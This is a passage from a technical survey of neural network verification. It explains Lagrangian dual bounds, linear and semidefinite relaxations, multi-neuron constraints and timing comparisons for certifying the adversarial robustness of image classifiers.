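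The relaxation is much tighter for the network trained to make the greedy bound small. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exact solver gave a definite answer for every image and found an error rate of 14.45%. The best linear program overstated this rate by 2.8 percentage points, and the greedy pass overstated it by 3.9. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the linear program was almost exact and clearly better than the greedy pass, but the network misclassified 39% of the images even without an attack. Tang also concludes from a theoretical analysis that the tightness of such bounds can depend heavily on the trained network.

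In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest $\epsilon$ at which each method could prove robustness. They used larger networks, including convolutional ones and one with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, and added a method that solves only the final linear program exactly and takes its intermediate bounds from the greedy pass. On MNIST, the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the attack succeeded was typically 1.5 to 5 times the largest proven $\epsilon$ for networks trained normally or on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. Neither linear programming method closed much of this gap. This evidence is weaker because it covers only ten images per dataset and part of the gap may come from the attack.

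These results also limit the Lagrangian dual, by the equivalence theorem. If we run the dual method to convergence for every hidden neuron and then for the output, as Dvijotham and colleagues suggest, its bounds converge to those of the best linear program. For the network trained on attacked images, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, more computation could not bring the verified error rate below 61.59%. A dual method that takes its intermediate bounds from a greedy pass, which requires less computation, cannot do better either.

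Salman and colleagues call this limit a "convex relaxation barrier". It applies to a single bound computed for the whole input set, and a complete verifier can get past it by splitting the problem into cases. Without splitting, minimising $g$ faster saves time but does not improve the best achievable bound.

### Constraints that tighten the linear program

The objective is linear, so maximising it over the convex hull of all real runs of the network would give the exact maximum violation. But describing that hull is as hard as the original verification problem. The triangle relaxation instead takes the hull of one activation at a time, using only its pre-activation and ignoring the values that produced it. Taking the hull of a larger part of the network can tighten the bound.

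Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still treat one neuron at a time, but they include the linear function that feeds it. Suppose a neuron computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs in $[-1, 1]$. Its pre-activation lies in $[-2, 2]$, so the triangle gives $y \le 1 + (x_1 + x_2)/2$. At $x = (1, -1)$, this allows an output of 1, although the true output is 0. The hull of all triples $(x_1, x_2, y)$ satisfies the stronger inequalities

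$$y \le 1 + x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad y \le 1 + x_2,$$

and $y \le 1 + x_2$ forces the output at that point to be 0. The triangle uses only the sum of the inputs, so it cannot distinguish $(1, -1)$ from $(0, 0)$, where the hull does allow an output of 1.

For a neuron with weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, let $p_i$ be the end of input $i$'s interval that makes $w_i x_i$ smallest, and $q_i$ the other end. For a group $I$ of inputs, let $\ell(I)$ be the pre-activation when the inputs in $I$ are at $p_i$ and all others are at $q_i$. If $\ell(I) \ge 0$ but adding one more input $h$ to the group makes it negative, then

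$$y \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i\,(x_i - p_i) + \frac{\ell(I)}{q_h - p_h}\,(x_h - p_h).$$

In the example, $\ell(\{1\}) = 0$ and $\ell(\{1, 2\}) = -2$, so taking $I = \{1\}$ and $h = 2$ gives $y \le x_1 + 1$. This inequality, together with $y \ge 0$, $y \ge w \cdot x + b$ and the input limits, describes the hull exactly.

The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but a solver does not need to list them all. Given a point that may violate some of them, it can sort the inputs by how far each has moved from $p_i$ towards $q_i$, as a fraction of its interval. It then adds inputs to $I$ in that order until $\ell(I)$ would become negative. This yields the most violated inequality, which the solver can add to the linear program before solving again. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a version that avoids sorting and takes time proportional to the number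 of inputs.

The gain can be large for neurons with many inputs. Suppose a neuron takes an even number $n$ of inputs in $[-1, 1]$, each with weight 1. When half the inputs are $1$ and half are $-1$, the triangle allows an output of $n/2$, while the new inequalities allow only 0. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built the inequalities into a linear programming method and a fast propagation method. In their experiments, the fast method verified more than solving the triangle relaxation exactly did. It therefore did better than the dual function $g$ could with any multipliers and the same intermediate bounds.

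These inequalities don't tighten the bound in the running example, because each neuron has only one input and its hull is still the triangle. To prove $y_1 - y_2 \le 0$, we need a constraint that involves both neurons. It has to use a link between their pre-activations, because if $z_1$ and $z_2$ could vary independently over the square, the joint hull would be the product of the two triangles, with no new inequality. Here the link is $z_1 = z_2$, which holds for every network input and gives $y_1 = y_2$. Adding $y_1 - y_2 \le 0$ to the linear program lowers its optimal value from $0.5$ to $0$.

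The Lagrangian dual would give the new constraint a non-negative multiplier $\nu$ and subtract $\nu(y_1 - y_2)$ from the objective. With $\nu = 1$ and all other multipliers at 0, the terms cancel and the bound is 0. In this small example, the constraint is the property we wanted to prove, so the hard part is deriving it. In a larger network, constraints on pairs of hidden neurons can tighten the bound on an output many layers later.

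Computing multi-neuron constraints for a whole network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore compute them for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from branch and bound, where similar scores identify the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bound most. For each chosen group, they consider sums and differences of the terms $x_k - a_k z_k$, where $a_k$ is the slope of a line that bounds neuron $k$, and look for an upper bound $t$ on each combination.

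To find $t$, the method splits the group into cases by which neurons are active, bounds the combination in each case, and keeps the largest result. In the running example, $y_1 - y_2$ equals $z_1 - z_2 = 0$ if both neurons are active, and 0 if both are inactive. One can be active and the other inactive only at $z_1 = z_2 = 0$, where the difference is also 0, so $t = 0$. The cases are used only to derive the constraint, so the verifier does not have to split the whole problem.

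Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a verifier that combines case splits with fast bounds, and used it once at the start of each run. They tested it on 344 robustness questions about small MNIST classifiers, with a limit of almost four hours per question. The new version solved 301, compared with 202 for ordinary Marabou. A variant that computed constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because it was too slow. Shmuel and Katz built that variant themselves, so its result does not show how other multi-neuron tools would have done.

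The benefit varied between networks. On a classifier with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, the number of solved questions rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On a network that combined ReLU, sign and max functions, the number stayed at 18 out of 36. On a small network with products and a softmax, the slow variant did best and solved all 36 questions, while the selective one solved 29. The multi-neuron constraints may not account for all of these gains. The new version also solves linear programs to tighten the intermediate bounds, whereas ordinary Marabou uses DeepPoly, whose bounds can be looser than those from the triangle relaxation alone.

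## Finding good multipliers, and how long it takes

The intermediate bounds limit how low the dual function can go. How close a search gets to that limit in a given time depends on where it starts, which step rule it follows and how long each step takes.

### Tightening the intermediate bounds

Adding a third neuron to the running example shows how much the limits matter. Let $y$ be the old output, which is always 0, and let the new neuron compute $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_3)$ with $z_3 = y - 0.6$. The true value of $w$ is also always 0.

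Interval arithmetic gives $y$ the range $[-1, 1]$ and $z_3$ the range $[-1.6, 0.4]$, so the new neuron is ambiguous, and the upper side of its triangle has slope $0.4/2 = 0.2$. The triangles of the first two neurons let $y$ reach $0.5$. At that point $z_3 = -0.1$, and $w$ can be as large as $0.2 \cdot (-0.1 + 1.6) = 0.3$. No choice of multipliers can therefore give an upper bound on $w$ below $0.3$.

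Suppose we first run the dual method on $y$, with the constant steps of $0.25$ used earlier. The third evaluation gives $y \le 0.75$, which lowers the upper limit on $z_3$ to $0.15$ and the best possible bound on $w$ to about $0.13$. The fifth evaluation gives $y \le 0.5$, so $z_3$ is at most $-0.1$. The third neuron is then always inactive, and the bound on $w$ is exactly 0, which no number of evaluations on the output alone could achieve.

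For a whole network, we have to process the layers in order, because the dual problem for a neuron uses the limits of all earlier layers. If the input set is a box, interval arithmetic is already exact for the first layer, so we only need to solve the two extra problems per neuron from the second layer on.

De Palma and colleagues give this count for a network whose hidden layers have $n_1, \dots, n_H$ neurons: $2(n_2 + \dots + n_H)$ problems. For the three CIFAR-10 classifiers in their timing study, it works out as follows:

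| Network | Neurons in each hidden layer | Extra problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,048, 1,024, 100 | 2,248 |
| Wide | 4,096, 2,048, 100 | 4,296 |
| Deep | 2,048, 2,048, 2,048, 512, 100 | 9,416 |

By comparison, verifying the robustness of one image takes nine output problems, one for each wrong label. Stopping early reduces the computation for each extra problem but not the number of problems. For a ReLU, a natural point to stop is when a limit reaches 0, because the neuron is then fixed and needs no relaxation. De Palma and colleagues still judged that iterative dual methods would become the bottleneck if a branch-and-bound verifier used them for every hidden neuron, so they took their intermediate bounds from single backward passes instead.

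### Where the search starts

The simplest start is to set all multipliers to zero, which gives the interval bound. We can instead start from the multipliers of a bound propagation method such as CROWN, which takes the same computation as one backward pass. De Palma and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, these multipliers reproduce the propagation method's bound exactly, so a search that keeps its smallest bound cannot end with a worse one. Bunel and colleagues had earlier started from the multipliers of Kolter and Wong. De Palma and colleagues switched to CROWN, which gave much tighter bounds on average with a similar amount of computation.

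Branch and bound offers an even better start, because a verifier that splits a case in two can copy the case's final multipliers to both halves. Splitting only shrinks the sets over which the dual function maximises, so with the same multipliers and the old intermediate bounds, the first bound for each half is at least as tight as the original case's final bound. A method that computes everything afresh in one backward pass cannot reuse earlier work in this way.

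### Step rules

The plain subgradient method uses the same step size for every multiplier. But one layer equation may fail by 50 and another by $0.05$, and no single step size suits both. Adam, an optimiser that is standard for training neural networks, adapts the step to each multiplier. It keeps a running average $m$ of the slope and a running average $v$ of the squared slope, and moves the multiplier $u$ by their ratio:

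$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1)\, s, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1 - \beta_2)\, s^2, \qquad u \leftarrow u - \alpha_t\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $s$ is the current slope, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are constants just below 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at 0. In the first step, every multiplier with a clearly nonzero slope moves by almost exactly $\alpha_t$, whether its equation fails by 50 or by $0.05$.

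Bunel and colleagues used Adam on both the 2018 dual and their own, with a step size that fell linearly from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$. For the 2018 dual they also tried constant steps and steps proportional to $1/t$, and both did worse. The convergence guarantee for plain subgradient steps does not cover Adam, but this affects only the tightness of the bound.

Inside branch and bound, where the search starts from inherited multipliers, they lowered the initial step size to $10^{-3}$. Adam's steps are usually no longer than the step size, so 260 steps on this schedule can move a multiplier by only about $0.14$. Such a run can therefore only refine a starting point that is already good.

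The pseudocode in both papers returns the bound at the last multipliers, not the smallest bound found along the way. The two should be close if the final steps are small, but keeping the smallest takes almost no extra computation.

### Multipliers from a second network

Each test image needs its own search for multipliers, though the searches have much in common. A second neural network can learn to output good multipliers. Because any multipliers give a valid bound, the network's mistakes can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. This would not work with Kolter and Wong's original dual, whose multipliers have to satisfy constraints that a network's approximate output would generally violate.

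Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, train the two networks together. The predictor classifies images. The verifier takes the predictor's activations on an image, together with the correct label, and outputs the multipliers. For each training image, the loss is

$$(1 - \kappa)\, \ell + \kappa \log(1 + g),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $g$ is the dual bound at the verifier's multipliers, and $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. Each training step changes the verifier's weights to lower $g$, and the predictor's weights to lower both terms. The predictor therefore learns to be easy to verify while the verifier learns to verify it.

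The printed loss contains $\log(1 + g)$, which is undefined when $g$ is $-1$ or less, and a proof with a comfortable margin can easily have such a bound. The program may have computed the similar function $\log(1 + e^g)$, which is defined for every $g$.

The experiments compared three verifiers. The constant verifier always outputs zeros, which amounts to training with interval bounds. The direct verifier predicts each layer's multipliers separately, using a small network that takes that layer's input and the label. The backward-forward verifier follows the structure of dynamic programming. Each term of the dual function involves the multipliers of at most two neighbouring layers, so in principle one could work back from the output, recording the best achievable value for every setting of a layer's multipliers, and then choose the best multipliers on a forward pass. Those best values have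 no convenient formula, so the verifier uses small neural networks in their place.

All predictors in the main comparison had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The table gives error rates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The perturbation size $\epsilon$ is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Training | Test error | Error under attack | Verified upper bound |
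|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | On attacked images | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| | Kolter and Wong | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| | Predictor and verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | On attacked images | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| | Kolter and Wong | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| | Predictor and verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 0.03$ | On attacked images | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
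| | Predictor and verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

Joint training beat Kolter and Wong's method on every measure where both had results. On MNIST it matched their result in 6 minutes, compared with their 5 hours. Dvijotham and colleagues estimated the speed-up at about 25 times after allowing for different graphics processors (GPUs). But training for provable robustness reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the test images without any attack. On SVHN, the network trained on attacked images was more accurate than the jointly trained one, both with and without an attack, but it had no proof of robustness.

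A separate experiment compared learned multipliers with zero multipliers at $\kappa = 1$, which removes the ordinary loss altogether. The better of the two learned verifiers lowered the verified error rate from 5.00% to 4.44% on MNIST, from 72.21% to 70.79% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.92% to 41.52% on SVHN. Each verifier trained its own predictor, so these gains combine better multipliers with networks that are easier to verify. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* calls the improvement "surprisingly small" and points to later work in which carefully tuned interval bounds alone produced state-of-the-art verified networks. In 2019 it was still an open question whether training needs tight bounds at all.

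The predicted multipliers were not always close to the best ones. On SVHN, the verified error rate was 41.52% with the predicted multipliers and 37.56% after full verification. The network seems to be the same in both cases, since its test error and its error under attack are identical, so the drop of about four percentage points came from better bounds. On MNIST, the two verified error rates were the same.

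After training, optimising the multipliers for 15 milliseconds per image was enough to reach almost the best bounds for the jointly trained MNIST network. Dvijotham and colleagues could not get any useful bound for convolutional networks trained on attacked images. They used smaller fully connected networks instead, with a penalty on large weights to make verification easier, but these still had weaker verified bounds than the jointly trained network at every time limit. How a network is trained can therefore matter more than how long its multipliers are optimised.

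### Duplicating variables instead of relaxing activations

For networks that someone else has trained, the remaining option is a faster search. Bunel and colleagues' variant of the dual needs fewer multipliers. It has two copies of every hidden pre-activation, $z_A^l = W^l x^l + b^l$, which the linear layer produces, and $z_B^l$, which the activation function receives. It relaxes only the equations $z_B^l = z_A^l$, with multipliers $\mu^l$. Each activation stays in the same subproblem as the linear layer after it, so this variant doesn't need $\lambda$.

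For ReLU networks, the resulting dual function $q(\mu)$ is the earlier $g(\lambda, \mu)$ with $\lambda^{l-1}$ fixed at $(W^l)^\top \mu^l$. Bunel and colleagues prove, in the notation used here, that

$$q(\mu) \le g(\lambda, \mu) \qquad \text{for every } \mu \text{ and } \lambda.$$

The two functions have the same minimum, so the variant can give a tighter bound before the optimum is reached, but not at the optimum.

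The five-multiplier version of the running example shows how large the difference can be. When $\mu = (-0.5, 0.5)$ and $\nu = -1$, their best values, but $\lambda$ is left at $(0, 0)$, the bound $g$ is $2$, which is worse than the interval bound. The variant sets $\lambda = (-1, 1)$ automatically and gives $0.5$, while a search on $g$ has to find those two numbers step by step.

One could also search on $g$ and evaluate $q$ just once, at the final $\mu$. Bunel and colleagues found that this improved most of the bounds, but that searching on $q$ from the start was better in the vast majority of cases.

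They also replaced the subgradient steps with a proximal method. It chooses the next multipliers by minimising

$$q(\mu) + \frac{\eta}{2}\, \|\mu - \mu_t\|^2,$$

where $\mu_t$ are the current multipliers and the second term discourages large moves. This is equivalent to maximising the usual objective minus a penalty of $\|z_B - z_A\|^2 / (2\eta)$ on the disagreement between the copies, and then updating

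$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t - \frac{z_B - z_A}{\eta}.$$

The penalised maximisation no longer has a closed-form solution, so the program solves it approximately with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Frank-Wolfe replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the point that maximises it, and moves part of the way towards that point. Finding the point takes the same calculation as evaluating $q$, and a short formula gives the best distance to move because the objective is quadratic along a line. The user still has to choose $\eta$, which limits how far the multipliers move in each update.

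The program evaluates $q$ exactly at the final multipliers, because an approximate solution of the penalised problem is not itself an upper bound on the maximum violation.

Each of these refinements makes a step slower. Running 260 steps on the 2018 dual takes about as long as running 160 subgradient steps or 100 proximal steps on the variant.

### The timing comparisons of 2020 and 2021

Bunel et al. and De Palma et al. first compared single bounds, without branching. The 2021 paper used the Wide network from the table above, trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and tested at $12/255$. For each image, every method bounded the nine differences between the correct label's score and each wrong label's score. As a reference, the commercial solver Gurobi solved the triangle relaxation to optimality on four processor cores. The dual methods ran on a single Titan V GPU, with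 the number of steps set so that they all took the same average time.

The results appear only as plots of running time and distance to Gurobi's optimum, but the ordering is clear. Interval bounds were by far the loosest. CROWN was much tighter, the 2018 dual improved on CROWN, the variant with subgradient steps was consistently tighter than the 2018 dual, and proximal steps gave still tighter bounds on average. Gurobi was by far the slowest, and the iterative methods took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. On a normally trained network with $\epsilon = 5/255$, the variant's advantage was larger, and the 2018 dual left some bounds rather loose even after 1,040 steps.

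Both papers also stopped Gurobi early, at its first iteration after the time needed for 400 proximal steps. This made its bounds much worse but hardly reduced the running time, because dual simplex iterations are slow.

According to both papers, the methods in this experiment computed upper bounds on the correct label's lead, so a negative bound would show that the network is vulnerable. The experiment therefore compares speed and tightness, not the number of images each method could certify as robust.

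The running times in the tables come from a second experiment, in which each method supplied the bounds for BaBSR, an existing branch-and-bound verifier. In each run, the verifier had to determine whether a perturbation could make a CIFAR-10 classifier prefer one particular wrong label. Runs had a one-hour limit, and unfinished runs count as 3,600 seconds in the averages. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the share of unfinished runs in brackets.

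| Bounding method | Base, 2020 | Wide, 2020 | Deep, 2020 | Base, 2021 | Wide, 2021 | Deep, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 (11%) | 2,912 (51%) | 3,007 (54%) | 1,352 (25%) | 1,237 (17%) | 783 (7%) |
| 2018 dual | 427 (7%) | 1,049 (20%) | 509 (10%) | 813 (20%) | 639 (13%) | 257 (4%) |
| Variant, subgradient steps | 377 (6%) | 920 (18%) | 390 (7%) | 776 (19%) | 562 (12%) | 229 (3%) |
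| Variant, proximal steps | 369 (6%) | 891 (18%) | 385 (7%) | 809 (20%) | 499 (10%) | 207 (3%) |
| Single backward passes | – | – | – | 2,418 (66%) | 3,043 (84%) | 2,055 (53%) |

The 2020 and 2021 results are not directly comparable. The 2020 tests covered 1,666, 300 and 250 questions for the three networks and ran Gurobi on one processor core. The 2021 tests covered 100 questions per network and ran Gurobi on six cores. The 2021 dual methods ran on one Titan Xp GPU.

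Most of the saving comes from replacing Gurobi with any of the iterative dual methods, whose steps take little compute and run on a GPU for hundreds of cases at once. Proximal steps cut the average time by 40% to 87% compared with Gurobi, but by only 0.5% to 24% compared with the 2018 dual. The theorem about the variant is correct, but the variant contributes less of the saving.

Gurobi's tighter bounds reduced the number of cases. On the Deep network in 2021, it examined 848 on average, compared with 18,140 for the proximal method. Dividing average time by average number of cases gives about $0.92$ seconds per case for Gurobi and $0.011$ for the proximal method. The proximal method took less time overall, despite its looser bounds, because it processed each case about 80 times as fast. Using the better of the CROWN and Kolter-Wong bounds, each computed in a single backward pass, was faster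 still per case, but these bounds were so loose that most runs timed out.

These figures reflect differences in implementation and hardware as well as in algorithms. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that suitability for GPUs is a large part of the dual methods' advantage. The choice of questions may also have hurt Gurobi, because the dataset's creators picked each perturbation size to make the question a certain difficulty for BaBSR, which used Gurobi for its bounds. All three networks had been trained with Kolter and Wong's method to make verification easier, so we can infer little from these times about verification-agnostic networks.

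De Palma and colleagues then varied the intermediate bounds, using proximal steps for the output and an improved rule for choosing splits. The table gives the average time, with the average number of cases in brackets.

| Intermediate bounds | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals or Kolter-Wong, updated after every split | 527 s (94,959) | 246 s (21,429) | 31 s (1,704) |
| CROWN or Kolter-Wong, updated after every split | 385 s (56,824) | 248 s (15,750) | 18 s (490) |
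| CROWN or Kolter-Wong, computed once at the start | 329 s (97,219) | 230 s (43,953) | 11 s (534) |

Computing the intermediate bounds once was faster on all three networks than updating them after every split, even though updating them meant fewer cases to examine. On the Wide network, computing them once was faster despite almost three times as many cases. The best intermediate bounds for a single proof are therefore not necessarily the best for a search over thousands of cases.

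The number of dual steps per case involves a similar trade-off. Early steps improve a bound more than later ones, and early splits in the search usually help more than later ones. BaDNB, the full verifier of De Palma and colleagues, starts with few steps per case. It increases the number once the expected gain from extra steps, scaled down for the extra time they take, exceeds the recent gain from splitting. According to the tables, this reduced the average time on the Wide network from 230 to 166 seconds, or by 28%, although the figure in the text is 40%.

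On two larger CIFAR-10 networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs, BaDNB left 5% and 14% of the questions unfinished, compared with 26% and 36% for BaBSR with Gurobi. These gains come from the whole design, including better splitting, so they do not measure the effect of the multipliers alone.

### Where multipliers survive in current verifiers

Leading verifiers still optimise multipliers, but most of these multipliers are now implicit in bound propagation. The clearest example is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues. The α and β in its name stand for numbers that it adjusts by gradient steps.

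The α values are the slopes of the lower lines that replace ambiguous ReLUs. In the backward pass described earlier, a neuron with a positive $\lambda$ gets $\mu = \alpha\lambda$, so changing a slope changes the multipliers of that neuron and of all the layers before it. Each bound has at most one slope per ambiguous neuron, far fewer than the free multipliers in $g$, but optimizing over slopes loses the convexity that $g$ has.

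The β values are the non-negative multipliers for splits. They are unnecessary in the dual function $g$, because $\mu$ already provides the same freedom. If a split makes a neuron active, $z$ lies in $[0, \overline{z}]$ and the neuron's term in $g$ is the maximum of $(\mu - \lambda) z$, which is 0 for every $\mu \le \lambda$. A plain backward pass always sets $\mu = \lambda$. With a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ on the constraint $z \ge 0$, the pass can use $\mu = \lambda - \beta$, so $\mu$ can take exactly the values that keep the term at 0. If the split makes the neuron inactive, the pass uses $\mu = \beta$ instead of 0, and the neuron's own term also stays at 0. In both cases, the change alters the terms of earlier layers, which may lower the bound.

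Other tools, such as the ordinary version of Marabou, do without a search and use the fixed slopes of DeepPoly.

*Clip-and-Verify* (December 2025) uses an explicit dual for a smaller task, bounding a linear function over a box when additional linear inequalities hold. Each inequality gets a non-negative multiplier, and the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, which is known as coordinate ascent when the dual is a maximisation. For example, suppose we want to maximise $x_1 + x_2$ with both variables in $[-1, 1]$ and $x_1 + 2x_2 \le 0$. With multiplier $\nu \ge 0$, the bound is the maximum of $(1 - \nu)\,x_1 + (1 - 2\nu)\,x_2$ over the box, which is

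$$|1 - \nu| + |1 - 2\nu|.$$

This function is piecewise linear, so its minimum lies at one of its kinks. It equals $0.5$ at $\nu = 0.5$ and $1$ at $\nu = 1$. The smaller value is the true maximum, reached at $x = (1, -0.5)$, whereas the box alone would give $2$. This calculation needs no step size and can run for many neurons at once.

With several multipliers, a search that changes one at a time can get stuck at a kink. In the two-neuron example at $\mu = (0, 0)$, changing either multiplier alone cannot bring the bound below 1, although changing both can bring it to $0.5$. A search that gets stuck still gives a valid bound, but a looser one.

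## Tighter bounds from quadratic and functional multipliers

With linear multipliers, the penalty for breaking a layer equation is proportional to the amount by which the equation fails. This is why the bound stops at the linear program's value. In the running example, the best multipliers subtract $0.5(z_1 - z_2)$ from the objective. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z/2 + |z|/2$, what remains is

$$\tfrac12 |z_1| - \tfrac12 |z_2|,$$

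which reaches $0.5$ at both $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Changing the linear penalty lowers the value at one of these points and raises it at the other.

A squared penalty lowers both. Subtract $b(z_1 - z_2)^2$ as well, for some $b > 0$. The new term is 0 whenever $z_1 = z_2$, so it doesn't affect real runs of the network and the bound stays valid. Let $t = |z_1 - z_2|$. Because $|z_1| - |z_2| \le t$, the objective is at most $t/2 - bt^2$. For $b \ge 0.25$, this is largest at $t = 1/(4b)$, where it equals

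$$\frac{1}{16b},$$

and the point $(t, 0)$ attains it. The bound is $0.25$ at $b = 0.25$ and $0.0625$ at $b = 1$. It approaches the true maximum of 0 as $b$ grows, but no finite $b$ reaches it.

Because $(z_1 - z_2)^2$ contains the product $z_1 z_2$, we can no longer maximise over each neuron separately. We can do the calculation by hand for two neurons, but maximising a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard in general, so practical methods for thousands of neurons use an upper bound on the inner maximum instead.

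### ReLUs as quadratic constraints

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, also remove the ReLU from the inner problem. Following Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, they replace $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with three inequalities:

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x(x - z) \le 0.$$

The first two inequalities make both factors of the product non-negative, so the third forces $x = 0$ or $x = z$. A fourth inequality, $(x - \underline{x})(x - \overline{x}) \le 0$, expresses the intermediate bounds. Each inequality gets a non-negative multiplier, and the resulting Lagrangian is a quadratic function of the activations. In a maximisation, we must subtract the multiplier times the left-hand side of each "$\le 0$" constraint. The printed Lagrangian adds these terms, which could give a value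 below the true maximum.

A small network shows what the quadratic constraints contribute. Let $x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1]$, $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and maximise $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. The true maximum is 2, but the triangle relaxation gives 3. The quadratic constraints imply, for any $s > 0$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{z}{2} + \frac{s}{2} + \frac{z^2}{8s}.$$

Adding this for both neurons and using $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 \le 2$ and $z_1^2 + z_2^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 \le 4$ gives an upper bound of $1 + s + 1/(2s)$. At $s = 1/\sqrt2$ this is $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, the best bound these constraints allow. The square of either pre-activation can reach 4, but the two squares add up to at most 4, a constraint the triangles don't include.

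In the running example, however, the same constraints give no improvement. The best bound from the quadratic Lagrangian is the value of a semidefinite program in which any random mixture of values is feasible if it satisfies the constraints on average. One such mixture, with $y_1$ and $y_2$ denoting the two ReLU outputs, has $x = 1$, $y_1 = 1$, $y_2 = 0$ half the time and $x = -1$, $y_1 = 0$, $y_2 = 0$ otherwise. The first case violates $y_2 \ge x$, but the averages of $y_2$ and $x$ are both 0, so the mixture is feasible. Its average output is $0.5$.

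Multiplying constraints closes this gap. Both $y_1$ and $y_2 - x$ are non-negative on real runs, so $y_1(y_2 - x) \ge 0$ is also valid, and likewise $y_2(y_1 - x) \ge 0$. With the quadratic ReLU constraints, they give $y_1^2 \le y_1 x \le y_1 y_2$ and $y_2^2 \le y_2 x \le y_1 y_2$. Adding the two gives $(y_1 - y_2)^2 \le 0$, so the outputs must be equal and the relaxation is exact. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) uses such products, known as RLT cuts. The number of products grows quickly with network size, so the paper uses a heuristic to select some of them.

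### Bounding the inner problem with an eigenvalue

Dathathri and colleagues bound the quadratic inner problem with the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. Rescale all the network's activations to $[-1, 1]$ and collect them in a vector $v$ with $N$ entries. For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian has the form $p + q \cdot v + \tfrac12 v \cdot Hv$. With $u = (1, v)$, it becomes

$$p + \tfrac12\, u \cdot Mu, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & q^\top \\ q & H \end{pmatrix}.$$

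Choose a number $\kappa_i \ge 0$ for each entry of $u$, and let $e$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa) - M$. For any vector $u$, $u \cdot (\mathrm{diag}(\kappa) - M)u$ is at least $e \|u\|^2$. Since every $u_i^2$ is at most 1,

$$p + \tfrac12\, u \cdot Mu \ \le\ p + \tfrac12 \Big( \sum_i \kappa_i + (N + 1) \max(0, -e) \Big).$$

The right-hand side is a valid bound for any non-negative multipliers and any $\kappa \ge 0$, so the method can still be stopped at any step. For example, suppose the Lagrangian is $v_1 v_2$, whose maximum is 1. With $\kappa = 0$, the smallest eigenvalue is $-1$ and the bound is $1.5$. With $\kappa = (0, 1, 1)$, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 and the bound is exactly 1.

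Interior-point solvers, the standard software for semidefinite programs, need memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons. For 10,000 activations, Dathathri and colleagues estimate about 10 petabytes. Their method uses the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates the eigenvector using only products of $M$ with a vector, so it never builds $M$ itself. Automatic differentiation computes each product in about the time of a few passes through the network, and memory use grows linearly with the number of activations.

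An approximate eigenvector overestimates $e$, so the resulting upper bound may be too low. The program therefore uses Lanczos only during the search and computes the final certificate with an exact eigendecomposition. On a large convolutional network, Lanczos took about $0.2$ seconds per step and the exact decomposition about 5 minutes.

### Results on verification-agnostic networks

Dathathri and colleagues compared their method with linear programming on the same 500 test images per dataset. The table gives the share of images that the network classified correctly under attack and the share that each method verified.

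| Network | $\epsilon$ | Under attack | Quadratic multipliers | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained for linear programming bounds | 0.1 | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, fully connected, trained on attacked images | 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained on attacked images | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
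| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

For the network trained to suit linear programming, the quadratic constraints add almost nothing. For the verification-agnostic networks, they verify most of the images that survive the attack, except on the largest network. On that network, the share of images verified is 31.2 percentage points below the share that survive the attack, versus 13.4 points for the smaller CIFAR-10 network. In preliminary experiments, the gap grew further with network size. These networks had about 10,000 and 20,000 activations, far fewer than image classifiers in ordinary use.

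A better optimiser would probably not close the gap. On a few small problems, the method's bounds were only slightly worse than those of an interior-point solver, which suggests that the relaxation itself is loose. However, taking intermediate bounds from CROWN instead of interval arithmetic almost closed the gap to the attack on three small MNIST networks.

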